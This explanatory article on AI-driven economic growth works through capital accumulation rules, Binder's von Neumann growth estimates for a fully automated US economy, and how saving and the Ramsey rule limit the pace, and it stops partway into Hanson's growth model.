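# Economic growth from AI: do institutions and risk tolerance limit how fast capital can accumulate?

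## Why would capital limit growth from AI?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what an economy produces. Economists attribute it to increases in labor and capital, and to better technology that lets the same workers and machines produce more. Capital means goods used to produce other goods and services, such as factories, power plants, robots and computer chips. If artificial intelligence (AI) and the robots it controls could do most human work, output would depend much less on the number of workers and much more on the number of machines and how fast the economy could add them.

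Economists disagree about how much faster such an economy would grow. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year. Some researchers think AI could bring explosive growth, meaning growth above 30% a year, while others expect a modest speed-up. People in this debate often conflate the claim that some obstacle would slow growth below what the technology allows with the claim that it would keep growth near its historical rate. An obstacle that cut growth from 30% to 10% would make only the first claim true.

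### The accumulation rule

Investment adds to the capital stock each year, and depreciation, the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete, subtracts from it. How much an economy invests depends on its gross saving rate, the share of output that people put into capital instead of consuming, including whatever merely replaces worn-out machines. This gives a simple rule:

growth rate of capital = saving rate × output-capital ratio − depreciation rate

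The output-capital ratio is yearly output divided by the value of the capital stock. If the ratio is 1/3, $3 of capital goes with $1 of yearly output. If people save 22% of that output, investment adds 7.3% to the capital stock each year, and after 5% depreciation the stock grows by about 2.3%. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use similar values for the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*: investment of 20% of output, 5% depreciation and $2.50 of capital per dollar of output, which imply capital growth of 3% a year. If people in the first example saved all output, capital would grow by about 28% a year. Saving could not raise capital growth further unless the output-capital ratio rose.

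A sudden gain in productivity does raise that ratio. If better software doubled what every machine produced, the ratio would rise to 2/3, and with a saving rate of 22%, capital would grow by 9.7% a year. But the economy would still have only the chips and power plants it had the day before, and it would have to build any new ones from later years' output.

In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software as capable and efficient as the human brain existed. That would roughly double the world's research workforce, but 10 million is small compared with the 165 million people in the US labor force alone.

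*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) makes the same point with a model in which machines take over every task while the amount of capital stays fixed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) Going from no automation to full automation doubles output if the economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labor. If it starts with ten times as much capital as labor, the same final technology raises output elevenfold.

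### Why labor is the usual limit

In today's economy, capital alone cannot sustain growth for long, because machines need people to operate them. A second excavator is of little use to a crew with one driver. When workers are scarce, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

In a standard model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only about 26%. Output per unit of capital in the example would fall from 0.33 to 0.21, and saving 22% of output would no longer cover depreciation. Capital would stop accumulating before then, once the stock had grown by about 78%. Rich countries have kept accumulating capital because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek.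 They found no sign in data up to 2025 that capital had become a close enough substitute for labor to change this pattern.

Labor used to grow with output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) describes a loop in which more output fed more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. This loop sped up growth over some 10,000 years. It broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because output can buy more AI systems.

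### AK growth and increasing returns

Suppose the second excavator drives itself, and machines can also build, repair and manage other machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so the output-capital ratio no longer falls as capital accumulates. Economists write this as Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is the output-capital ratio. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With AK growth, the economy expands at a steady rate equal to the saving rate times A, minus depreciation.

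This removes the ceiling, but it doesn't by itself make growth fast. With A at 1/3 and saving at 22%, a fully automated economy would grow by the same 2.3% a year as before, but it could keep growing indefinitely. Growth would be faster only if machines could reproduce themselves faster or people saved more.

The fully automated economy that Korinek and Suh simulate grows by 18% a year. It has an output-capital ratio of 1/2 and depreciation of 10%, and their formula for saving implies that households invest 56% of output. If households invested 22% instead, the capital accumulation rule would give long-run growth of 1% a year. Most of the 18% therefore comes from an assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption.

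Growth accelerates if A keeps rising. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, robots might double their numbers one year and triple them the next. The usual reason to expect this is research. Output pays for AI researchers, their discoveries raise A, and the higher A yields more output to spend on research. The economy then has increasing returns, meaning that doubling everything people can invest in more than doubles output. In the equations, output can reach infinity in finite time. Some physical limit must prevent this in reality, so the useful question is how high the growth rate gets before that happens.

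### The argument of Erdil and Besiroglu

Much of the present debate goes back to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which Erdil and Besiroglu wrote at the research group Epoch AI. They build on Davidson's report and describe three routes to growth of 30% a year.

The first works through research. Estimates for the US economy imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, an exponent of 0.32. Suppose that doubling all machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by 2 to the power β. With the research effect included, output more than doubles if β + 0.32 exceeds 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Growth would therefore accelerate even if scarce land or energy caused fairly strong diminishing returns.

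Their second argument leaves out research and treats AI workers as something people can buy. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on estimates of the brain's computing rate and of hardware prices at the time. At that price, growth passes 30% a year if people save 20% of output, or if they save 40% and capital depreciates by about 30% a year. Under the accumulation rule, both cases imply an output-capital ratio of about 1.5, more than four times the ratio in the example above. The table shows how much growth depends on this ratio.

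| Gross saving rate | Capital growth, ratio 1/3 | Capital growth, ratio 2/3 | Capital growth, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 28% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 21.7% | 55% |
| 100% | 28.3% | 61.7% | 145% |

*Yearly growth of capital with 5% depreciation.*

So the case for explosive growth rests mainly on AI workers being very cheap for what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge how uncertain this is. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at the prices they used. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that a rush of buyers would cause. But they expected the cost of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would make AI workers cheaper.

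The third argument is that automation could cause a one-time jump in output. If people still did 10% of tasks and machines did the rest in almost unlimited quantity, output could rise a hundredfold under moderate assumptions about how much the tasks depend on one another. If that took 18 years or less, growth would average about 30% a year or more. But this assumes that the machines already exist, which is the point in question. The authors note that if AI never supplied more than nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

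### Does AK growth rest on a knife edge?

Two months later, Sam Hammond replied in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He objected that AK models depend on a "knife edge" assumption that output rises exactly in proportion to capital. If output rises slightly less than that, diminishing returns eventually cause growth from accumulation to fade. If it rises slightly more, output accelerates toward infinity. He wrote that economists usually treat such models as toys.

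Hammond is right about the mathematics, but "eventually" can be a long time. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5% today and see no clear rise in it. If resources earned 5% and capital earned the rest, a hundredfold increase in capital would lower the output-capital ratio by only about a fifth. Over that increase, growth would slow from 28% to 21% a year in an economy that saved everything. In one that saved 22%, it would fall from 2.3% to 0.8%, because that economy started so close to the point where investment only covers depreciation. The objection is therefore weak for an economy that is already growing fast but quite strong for one that is barely accumulating capital.

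Continued technological progress changes the long-run answer. Trammell and Korinek show that, with a fixed resource, steady growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. Full automation would raise capital's share from 33% to 95%, so progress of 1% a year would support growth of 20% instead of 1.5%. These are long-run rates, however, and the economy would move slowly from one to the other. Starting from a ratio of 1/3 and 22% saving, output would grow by about 3% a year at first and take about 70 years to reach 8%. The reply to Hammond therefore shows that high growth does not require a knife-edge condition, but not that it would come soon.

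Hammond also cites evidence that US research productivity halves every 13 years, and expects the return to research to fall toward zero without major breakthroughs. The 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument already allows for ideas getting harder to find, though not for that trend getting worse, and their second argument doesn't depend on research. Hammond further argues that if owners of capital reinvested all their income, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This objection applies to the case in which people save everything, but much less to saving rates of 20% or 40%.

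He forecasts that growth will temporarily rise above its historical rate, possibly dramatically, but will never sustain 30% a year.

### What if people still do some of the work?

A more serious objection, at least for the next few decades, is that automation may stay incomplete. Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks in which output depends on the weakest link. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, at 0.3. At any value below one, total output stays finite even with an endless supply of some tasks.

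Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that making it infinitely productive would add at most about 2% to GDP. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would add 18%. These figures seem hard to reconcile with Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold jump. The gap comes partly from the choice of elasticity and partly from what happens to the workers whom machines replace. Jones and Tonetti hold the inputs to the remaining tasks fixed, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu move every freed worker into them. With a tenth of the economy left to automate and an elasticity of one half, the first method gives a tenfold gain and the second a hundredfold gain. Some freed workers would surely move, so 18% is probably too low as a long-run figure, but retraining them as nurses or electricians would take time.

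In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business since 1950. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In that case, growth eventually falls back toward the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year.

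Several economists argue that the weak links will not last. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work, and concludes that the economy eventually automates every task essential for growth, though people may keep doing other work. Output then grows in line with computing power. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), growth becomes explosive even when tasks depend heavily on one another and capital wears out quickly, because production generates data that lets machines take over more tasks. Without capital accumulation, automation of the last tasks in the model is very slow.

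Both replies concern the long run and leave the timing open. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. On that view, labor remains the main limit for some time, and extra machines bring modest returns until late in the process. Capital becomes the main limit when AI and robots can do nearly all essential work.

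### The race between automation and capital

Wages also depend on how fast capital grows. In Korinek and Suh's model, labor stays scarce, and workers earn more than equivalent machines, only while there is enough capital per worker. The amount needed rises steeply with automation. If one machine is defined as enough capital to replace one worker, then keeping labor scarce takes more than one machine per worker when machines can do half of all tasks, more than nine at 90%, and more than ninety-nine at 99%. With less capital than this, some people compete with machines for the same tasks, and the wage drops to what a machine earns. This can happen well before full automation.

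Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the result as a race between automation, which tends to pull wages down, and the accumulation of capital that complements the remaining human tasks, which pushes them up. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise, but faster automation slows their growth because capital cannot keep up. Above 18%, wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work and stay there. Anything that slowed investment without slowing automation would lower these thresholds and make a fall in wages more likely.

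Their four scenarios show the range:

- When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it.
- Full automation within 20 years leads to growth of 18% a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete.
- Full automation within five years brings the collapse after about three.
- In a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult human tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

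### Four possible limits

If AI replaces most labor, four things could limit how fast capital grows. The first is how quickly machines, and the mines, factories and power plants behind them, can make more of themselves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. The second is saving, since whatever people consume cannot become new machines. The third is risk, since firms and investors may refuse to fund a data center or chip factory that could lose most of its value, even when its expected return is high. The fourth is institutions, meaning the laws, agencies, banks and companies that permit, finance and use new capital. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth, but Hammond doubted that present institutions could survive even a fraction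 of that pace.

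## How fast could automated capital reproduce itself?

Even if people consumed nothing and investors ignored risk, a fully automated economy could grow only as fast as its machines could build more machines. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this limit, called the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Peskin (2019) explains in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that von Neumann's model consists of processes that turn some goods into others, with no distinction between producers and consumers. The model suits an economy whose workers are robots, but it describes an economy with human workers poorly because factories can't make people.

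### An example with machines and steel

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and building a machine takes two tons of steel. Each year, a machine in a factory builds one new machine, a machine in a steel mill makes four tons of steel, and 5% of all machines wear out. The economy starts with 300 machines, 200 in factories and 100 in steel mills. The mills make 400 tons of steel, exactly enough for the factories to build 200 machines. Fifteen old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 185, or 61.7%, in the first year.

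No other split allows faster steady growth. Moving machines from the mills to the factories would leave some idle for lack of steel, and moving them the other way would leave some steel unused. Building one machine per year takes one and a half machines, one to build it and half of one to make its steel. The output-capital ratio is therefore 2/3, and with everything reinvested, the accumulation rule gives growth of 2/3 − 5% = 61.7% a year.

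With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the goods that production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital that industries need to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g at which all industries can grow together at the same rate. In the general version, the economy can also choose among several ways to make each good. *On the Von Neumann Economic Growth Problem* states this version as finding the largest factor by which the output of every good can exceed the amount used as input.

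In the example, new machines start work at the end of the year. If they started as soon as they were ready, growth would compound within the year, and a rate of 0.617 would raise the stock by 85% in a year. The rates below compound continuously in this way. Dividing 0.69 by the rate gives the doubling time in years. Explosive growth, meaning growth above 30% a year, corresponds to a rate above 0.26.

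### Binder's estimate for the US economy

Published figures for A, B and D exist for real economies. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and, according to Binder, used it in 1945 to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government takes years to assemble the detailed tables, so the latest describe 2017.

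Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series he posted on LessWrong as djbinder. He uses tables of about 400 industries, adds the roads, water systems and public power utilities that they depend on, and assumes that robots and AI replace all workers but technology otherwise stays the same.

The result depends heavily on how many hours factories run. If labor cost nothing, US capital could grow at a rate of 0.61 with plants operating as they do now. The rate rises to 0.85 under what the Census Bureau calls emergency utilization, in which plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. Binder then adds labor costs, increasing difficulty in extracting resources, and construction time to the calculation.

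| Cumulative assumptions | Current hours | Emergency utilization | No stops at all | Doubling time, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Workers replaced by robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier resources | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |

*Von Neumann growth rates per year, from Binder's series.*

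Each step slows growth, but even at a rate of 0.45, output rises by 57% a year. The actual rate would be lower because people would consume part of the output. If longer hours also made machines wear out faster, the rates at emergency utilization would fall by about another 0.025.

Binder assumes that replacing a worker takes computing power, plus a robot body if the job is physical. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock at $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that a quadrillion operations a second is probably enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers, and it costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center. At these prices, robots and data centers make up only about 2% of output in the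 fastest-growing mix of industries, so they slow growth very little.

### Ores and energy

For the third row of the table, Binder assumes that mines and wells need twice as much capital per unit of output. Metals account for little of the slowdown. He estimates that poorer metal ores would slow growth by about 0.02 a year in total. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, and Binder estimates that supplying an economy five times as large would double the capital needed per ton of copper. But iron remains plentiful, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring.

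Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building five times today's capital stock with present methods would take more than remains. Coal could power growth for much longer, but burning it would cause severe climate change. If the economy gave up fossil fuels instead, growth would be noticeably slower than the 0.70 in the table. Before construction lags, Binder gets 0.50 with nuclear power at projected 2030 costs and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not power a grid through a winter night. With construction lags, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, as Binder acknowledges in a later article.

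That is still explosive growth. With nothing else slowing the economy, the rate would fall below 0.26 only if mines and wells needed well over ten times as much capital.

### Construction time

An unfinished power plant ties up steel and machinery that could otherwise be used to make more of both. The faster the economy grows, the more production is lost this way. At a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.8 per year, output grows about fivefold in two years, so leaving materials in a building site for that long means losing a lot of production.

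Part 3 of the series explains the effect with a single industry. If all new capital starts work after a delay of τ years, the growth rate solves g = r × e^(−gτ), where r is the rate without any delay. With r at 0.8, a one-year delay cuts growth to 0.49 and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.38. More productive machines help less when most of the time goes into waiting for them, so doubling r to 1.6 with the two-year delay raises growth only to 0.54.

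In the full model, buildings and other structures make up about half of capital, and equipment makes up the rest. The next table shows how growth at emergency utilization depends on the lag for each, before any adjustment for costlier resources.

| Lag for structures | No lag for equipment | Six-month lag for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
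| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

These lags are roughly half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before opening. A two-year lag for structures therefore means four-year projects, and it lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. Binder's main estimate assumes a lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which implies about a year to build a factory. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and permits can add more time.

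Binder also leaves out queues. He counts the three months it takes to make a power transformer, although buyers now wait years for one. Leaving out queues makes sense for an economy already growing at its maximum rate, because it would have enough transformer factories, but today's economy has too few.

### Getting there from today's economy

In the two-industry example, a shortage of machine factories slows growth at first. Suppose that only 100 of the 300 machines are in machine factories and 200 are in steel mills. The factories can build only 100 machines in the first year, and the stock of machines grows by 28%. If all 100 new machines go to the factories, growth rises to 46% in the second year. It reaches 62% in the third if a few of the second year's new machines go to the mills and the rest go to the factories.

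The US economy is far from its fastest-growing mix of industries. In that mix, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction would make up 20%, compared with 5%. Part 2 of the series models the transition using 71 broad industries. In the model, a planner directs all investment but must keep consumption and net exports at their present levels.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start out small relative to what the expansion needs. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities output to measure the size of the whole economy, since everything takes energy to make.

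At emergency utilization, this measure doubles in 2.4 years if new capital starts work immediately. With an average lag of six months, the first doubling takes 4.1 years and the second takes 1.9 more. With a one-year lag, they take 5.6 and 2.2 years. Running plants day and night matters as much as building quickly, because at today's operating hours the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without lags. Doubling in about four years means average growth of 18% a year. By this measure, growth in the first few years after full automation would be several times its historical rate but not yet explosive.

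Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most. Much of today's surplus capital is housing, which is not useful for building factories, and people still want to live in it.

Growth could start from a small investment. In a simpler version of the model, investors build a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they put 13% of US output into it each year, roughly what the country now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, output doubles in about twelve years. So even if most investors were reluctant, the expansion would be delayed but not prevented, as long as a few were willing to fund it and some government allowed it.

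But the planner's path is a best case. Private investors would have to guess which factories the economy was going to need, and would sometimes guess wrong. Binder also omits most adjustment costs, the extra cost of adding capital quickly. Apart from the lags, building a hundred steel mills at once in the model costs a hundred times as much as building one. In practice, the builders would bid up the price of cranes and furnaces.

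### Comparison with evidence on robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, nanotechnology lets very small machines build any structure that physics allows.

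Their one-year figure for robot factories matches Binder's, though the two are not fully independent because Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. Their tenfold increase under human labor is harder to reconcile with his results. Binder finds that utilities output takes 4.9 years to rise eightfold, even with robots doing all the work day and night and no construction lags. AI managers could get more out of each kilowatt-hour, but a tenfold increase within a few years would require a large improvement in energy efficiency.

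In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. That trend is weak evidence about future growth, because output was tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was about 570,000 and doubled only every eight years.

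Wartime production gives some evidence of how much a surge in demand could speed up growth. US output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War raised that to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber production went from roughly flat to growing 4.65-fold a year, though building the industry almost from nothing still took four years. Across the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar speed-up for drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots would imply doubling every 10 to 16 months, close to Binder's doubling times.

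Denain and Rivière then asked what would limit production of humanoids. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. Most parts are plentiful, but humanoids also need precision gearboxes at their joints. Existing suppliers make enough of these for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if humanoid makers bought all of them. If demand rose sharply at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

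Binder's transition path has about 20 million robots after four years. To match that, manufacturers would have to reach the upper half of the plausible range in three years and then double output again. So his early numbers are optimistic but not absurd. The comparison covers only the start of the process, because Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume that people still run the factories.

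### Production methods and dollar values

Binder's estimate is probably too low because it holds production methods fixed at those of 2017. Companies chose those methods when labor was expensive, and many of their costs exist only because they employ people. In Part 3, Binder removes offices, payroll services, driver's cabs and other things only human workers need, which raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 with construction lags included. He also notes that older factories used more workers and less capital for the same output. The shift toward capital has more than halved the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy since 1947, and some of the old methods would become attractive again if robots made labor cheap.

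With all his changes to production methods, Binder's central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper part of this range is much less certain than the gain from removing offices. It relies partly on building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and the AI model Claude estimated the limits of this approach without any measurements. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of scarce resources for these faster rates.

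Prices alone do not affect the result, even though the tables record dollars and growth depends on physical quantities such as tons and kilowatt-hours. Suppose that in the two-industry example steel costs $1,000 a ton and a machine costs $10,000. Each dollar of machines takes 20 cents of steel, and each dollar of yearly steel output takes $2.50 of machines, so supplying the steel for each dollar of yearly machine output takes 50 cents of machines. If the price of steel doubles, the figures become 40 cents and $1.25, and their product is still 50 cents.

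Dollar figures mislead when they lump unlike products together or when companies book profits far from their factories. Grouping the US economy into 45 industries instead of about 400 lowers the rate with free labor and current hours from 0.61 to 0.54. For Ireland, the same method gives an implausible 1.14, because multinational companies report large profits there without owning matching factories. Binder excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because their capital data look faulty. The other 16 rich countries average 0.54 and range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Given these gaps, the second decimal place in his US estimates means little, but the rates for all the countries are far above ordinary growth.

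### Robots, chips and full automation

The price of automated labor matters more than Binder's later article suggests. The article says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his own tables that increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Ten times his robot price is $300,000, which is in line with his figure for the present cost of humanoids, though he expects mass production to bring it below $100,000. Computing is the larger uncertainty. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match a brain spans four orders of magnitude, so it could take a hundred times as much as Binder assumes, while Binder's pessimistic case allows for only ten times as much.

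Chip production could also be a bottleneck, but the tables are poorly suited to testing this. The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder has to assume that a chip factory needs as much capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, though it almost certainly needs more. In a forum reply (posted as djbinder), he argues that chips are a small part of the capital required and that the economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. He grants that he may have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

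His argument is convincing for an economy that has had time to adjust, but less so for the first few years. New chip factories need specialized equipment, such as the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and only a handful of firms make it. Those firms would have to expand production before anyone could equip the new factories, however much money was available. A chip shortage could therefore slow the replacement of workers for some time, even while steel and electricity output grew quickly.

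Finally, Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work in the industries that produce capital. This is a weaker assumption than automating the whole economy, since it covers mining, construction, power and manufacturing but not medicine, law or childcare, but it is still a strong one. When Jones and Tonetti hold the set of automated tasks fixed in their account of US growth, productivity growth falls sharply, even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do.

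Binder answers that workers freed from other tasks could do whatever robots cannot. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. On his transition path with six-month lags, that growth would take roughly nine years, and he expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks by then. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he assumes that freed workers could move straight into the remaining jobs, but retraining would slow them down.

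## How much would people reinvest, and how does risk change the answer?

Binder's von Neumann growth rates leave out consumption. The usual way to estimate how much people would consume and reinvest comes from Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much of its output a nation should save. His method weighs the return on investment against two reasons to consume now: people are impatient, and people who expect to be richer later will gain less from an extra dollar then.

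### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a household consumes a dollar less today and invests it at a net return r, meaning the return after depreciation. A year later it can consume 1 + r dollars more. Impatience, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which the household marks down future enjoyment just because it comes later. If the household's consumption is also growing at rate g, an extra dollar will bring less enjoyment next year than today. The parameter θ measures how much less: when consumption is 1% higher, an extra dollar is worth θ% less. A high θ means a strong wish for even consumption. Saving the dollar is just worthwhile when

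r = ρ + θg

If the return is higher than this, the household gains by saving more. That lowers its consumption now and raises it later, so g rises until the two sides match. Solving for growth gives the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − ρ) / θ

With a 50% return and 2% impatience, consumption grows 48% a year if θ is 1, 24% if θ is 2, and 12% if θ is 4. With AK growth, the return doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so capital and output grow at the same rate as consumption. The accumulation rule then gives the amount people invest. With 5% depreciation, a 50% net return means an output-capital ratio of 0.55.

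| Wish for even consumption (θ) | Growth rate | Doubling time | Gross saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 1.4 years | 96% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 2.2 years | 67% |
| 2 | 24% | 2.9 years | 53% |
| 4 | 12% | 5.8 years | 31% |

*Growth rates compound continuously.*

Even in the last row, people would have to save more than the 22% of output used in the earlier examples. If they kept saving 22%, this economy would grow by about 7% a year. Growth would stay at 3% only if they cut saving to about 15% of output just as investment became far more rewarding. So reluctance to save could easily prevent explosive growth, but it probably couldn't keep growth near its historical rate.

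Ramsey's rule determines how fast consumption should grow but not where it should start. If people start by consuming too much, they eventually use up their capital, and if they consume too little, they accumulate capital that nobody ever benefits from. When θ is 2, consumption should start at 47% of output. People who now consume 78% would have to cut their consumption by about 40% and would regain their old standard of living after about two years. That is a large sacrifice, even briefly, and it's one reason to expect people to save less at first than the rule requires. Binder's transition model avoids the cut by holding consumption at its present level.

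Under the rule, faster growth also raises the return people require. With θ at 1.5 and impatience at 2% a year, people whose consumption grows by 2% a year will fund any safe project that returns at least 5%. If their consumption grows by 30% a year, they require 47%, because they will soon be so much richer that an extra dollar later is worth little to them.

Ramsey meant his method as advice to a government, and he thought it should leave out impatience. Discounting the well-being of later generations, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) calculates the saving rates implied by values that three economists used in their work on climate change, assuming a 5% return and no depreciation. William Cline's values (θ of 1.5 and no impatience)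 imply saving 67% of output, William Nordhaus's (θ of 1 and impatience of 3%) imply 40%, and Nicholas Stern's (θ of 1 and impatience of 0.1%) imply 98%. The encyclopedia calls the last figure outlandish because it would apply no matter how poor the country was.

At a 50% return, the same values give 67%, 94% and almost 100%. Nordhaus's economy, the slowest of the three at a 5% return, grows 47% a year, faster than Cline's at 33%. A few percentage points of impatience matter a lot when capital returns 5% but very little when it returns 50%, where most of the disagreement is about θ.

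### What the rule does to Binder's estimates

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies the Ramsey rule to the estimates that already include labor costs, scarcer resources and construction lags. At emergency utilization, the growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years. At today's operating hours, the growth rate falls from 0.45 to 0.23, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth.

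These results correspond to a θ of about 1.5 and impatience of about 10% a year, well above the 2% or 3% that economists often assume. Binder allows a high value because rapid growth driven by AI may be dangerous. If people think a war or some other catastrophe may destroy what they have saved, they will discount the future more. With 2% impatience, growth at emergency utilization would be 0.38 instead of 0.32.

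Binder cites estimates of θ between about 1 and 2. He also cites a survey of more than 200 economists on how to set θ in Ramsey models. The most common answer was 1, and the average was 1.35. With θ at 2 and impatience at 10%, growth would be about 25% a year, again just below the explosive threshold. To bring growth down to 3% a year, θ would have to be about 19 or impatience about 55% a year, both far above anything in this evidence.

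But the evidence comes from people whose incomes grow by a few percent a year. At a rate of 0.32, consumption would rise about 25-fold in a decade, and nobody has measured how much people would value further consumption after that. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong raised this objection, asking who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that an arms race or an ideological project can absorb any amount of output. The reader answered that these were special scenarios, and that people who predict very fast growth don't say it depends on them.

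In the Ramsey rule, the reader's objection means that θ rises as people get richer, so growth slows with time. That slowdown seems plausible, but probably not for the first few doublings. Binder notes that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But the owners of the machines may not want to meet that demand, since most of the people with unmet needs have little money.

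### Hanson's slow and fast modes

If saving responds so strongly to returns, it's odd that two centuries of better technology raised growth so little. The economist Robin Hanson offered an explanation in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (*Journal of Transhumanism*, 1998), which treats growth as a market for investment capital. People's preferences determine how much capital they supply at each rate of return, and technology determines the demand, meaning how many projects could pay that return.

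The model has four equations, given here with some of his symbols changed to match the Ramsey rule:

- Supply of capital: r = ρ + θg
- Demand for capital: T = T(s)
- The investor's share: r = iT
- Accounting: g + n = sT

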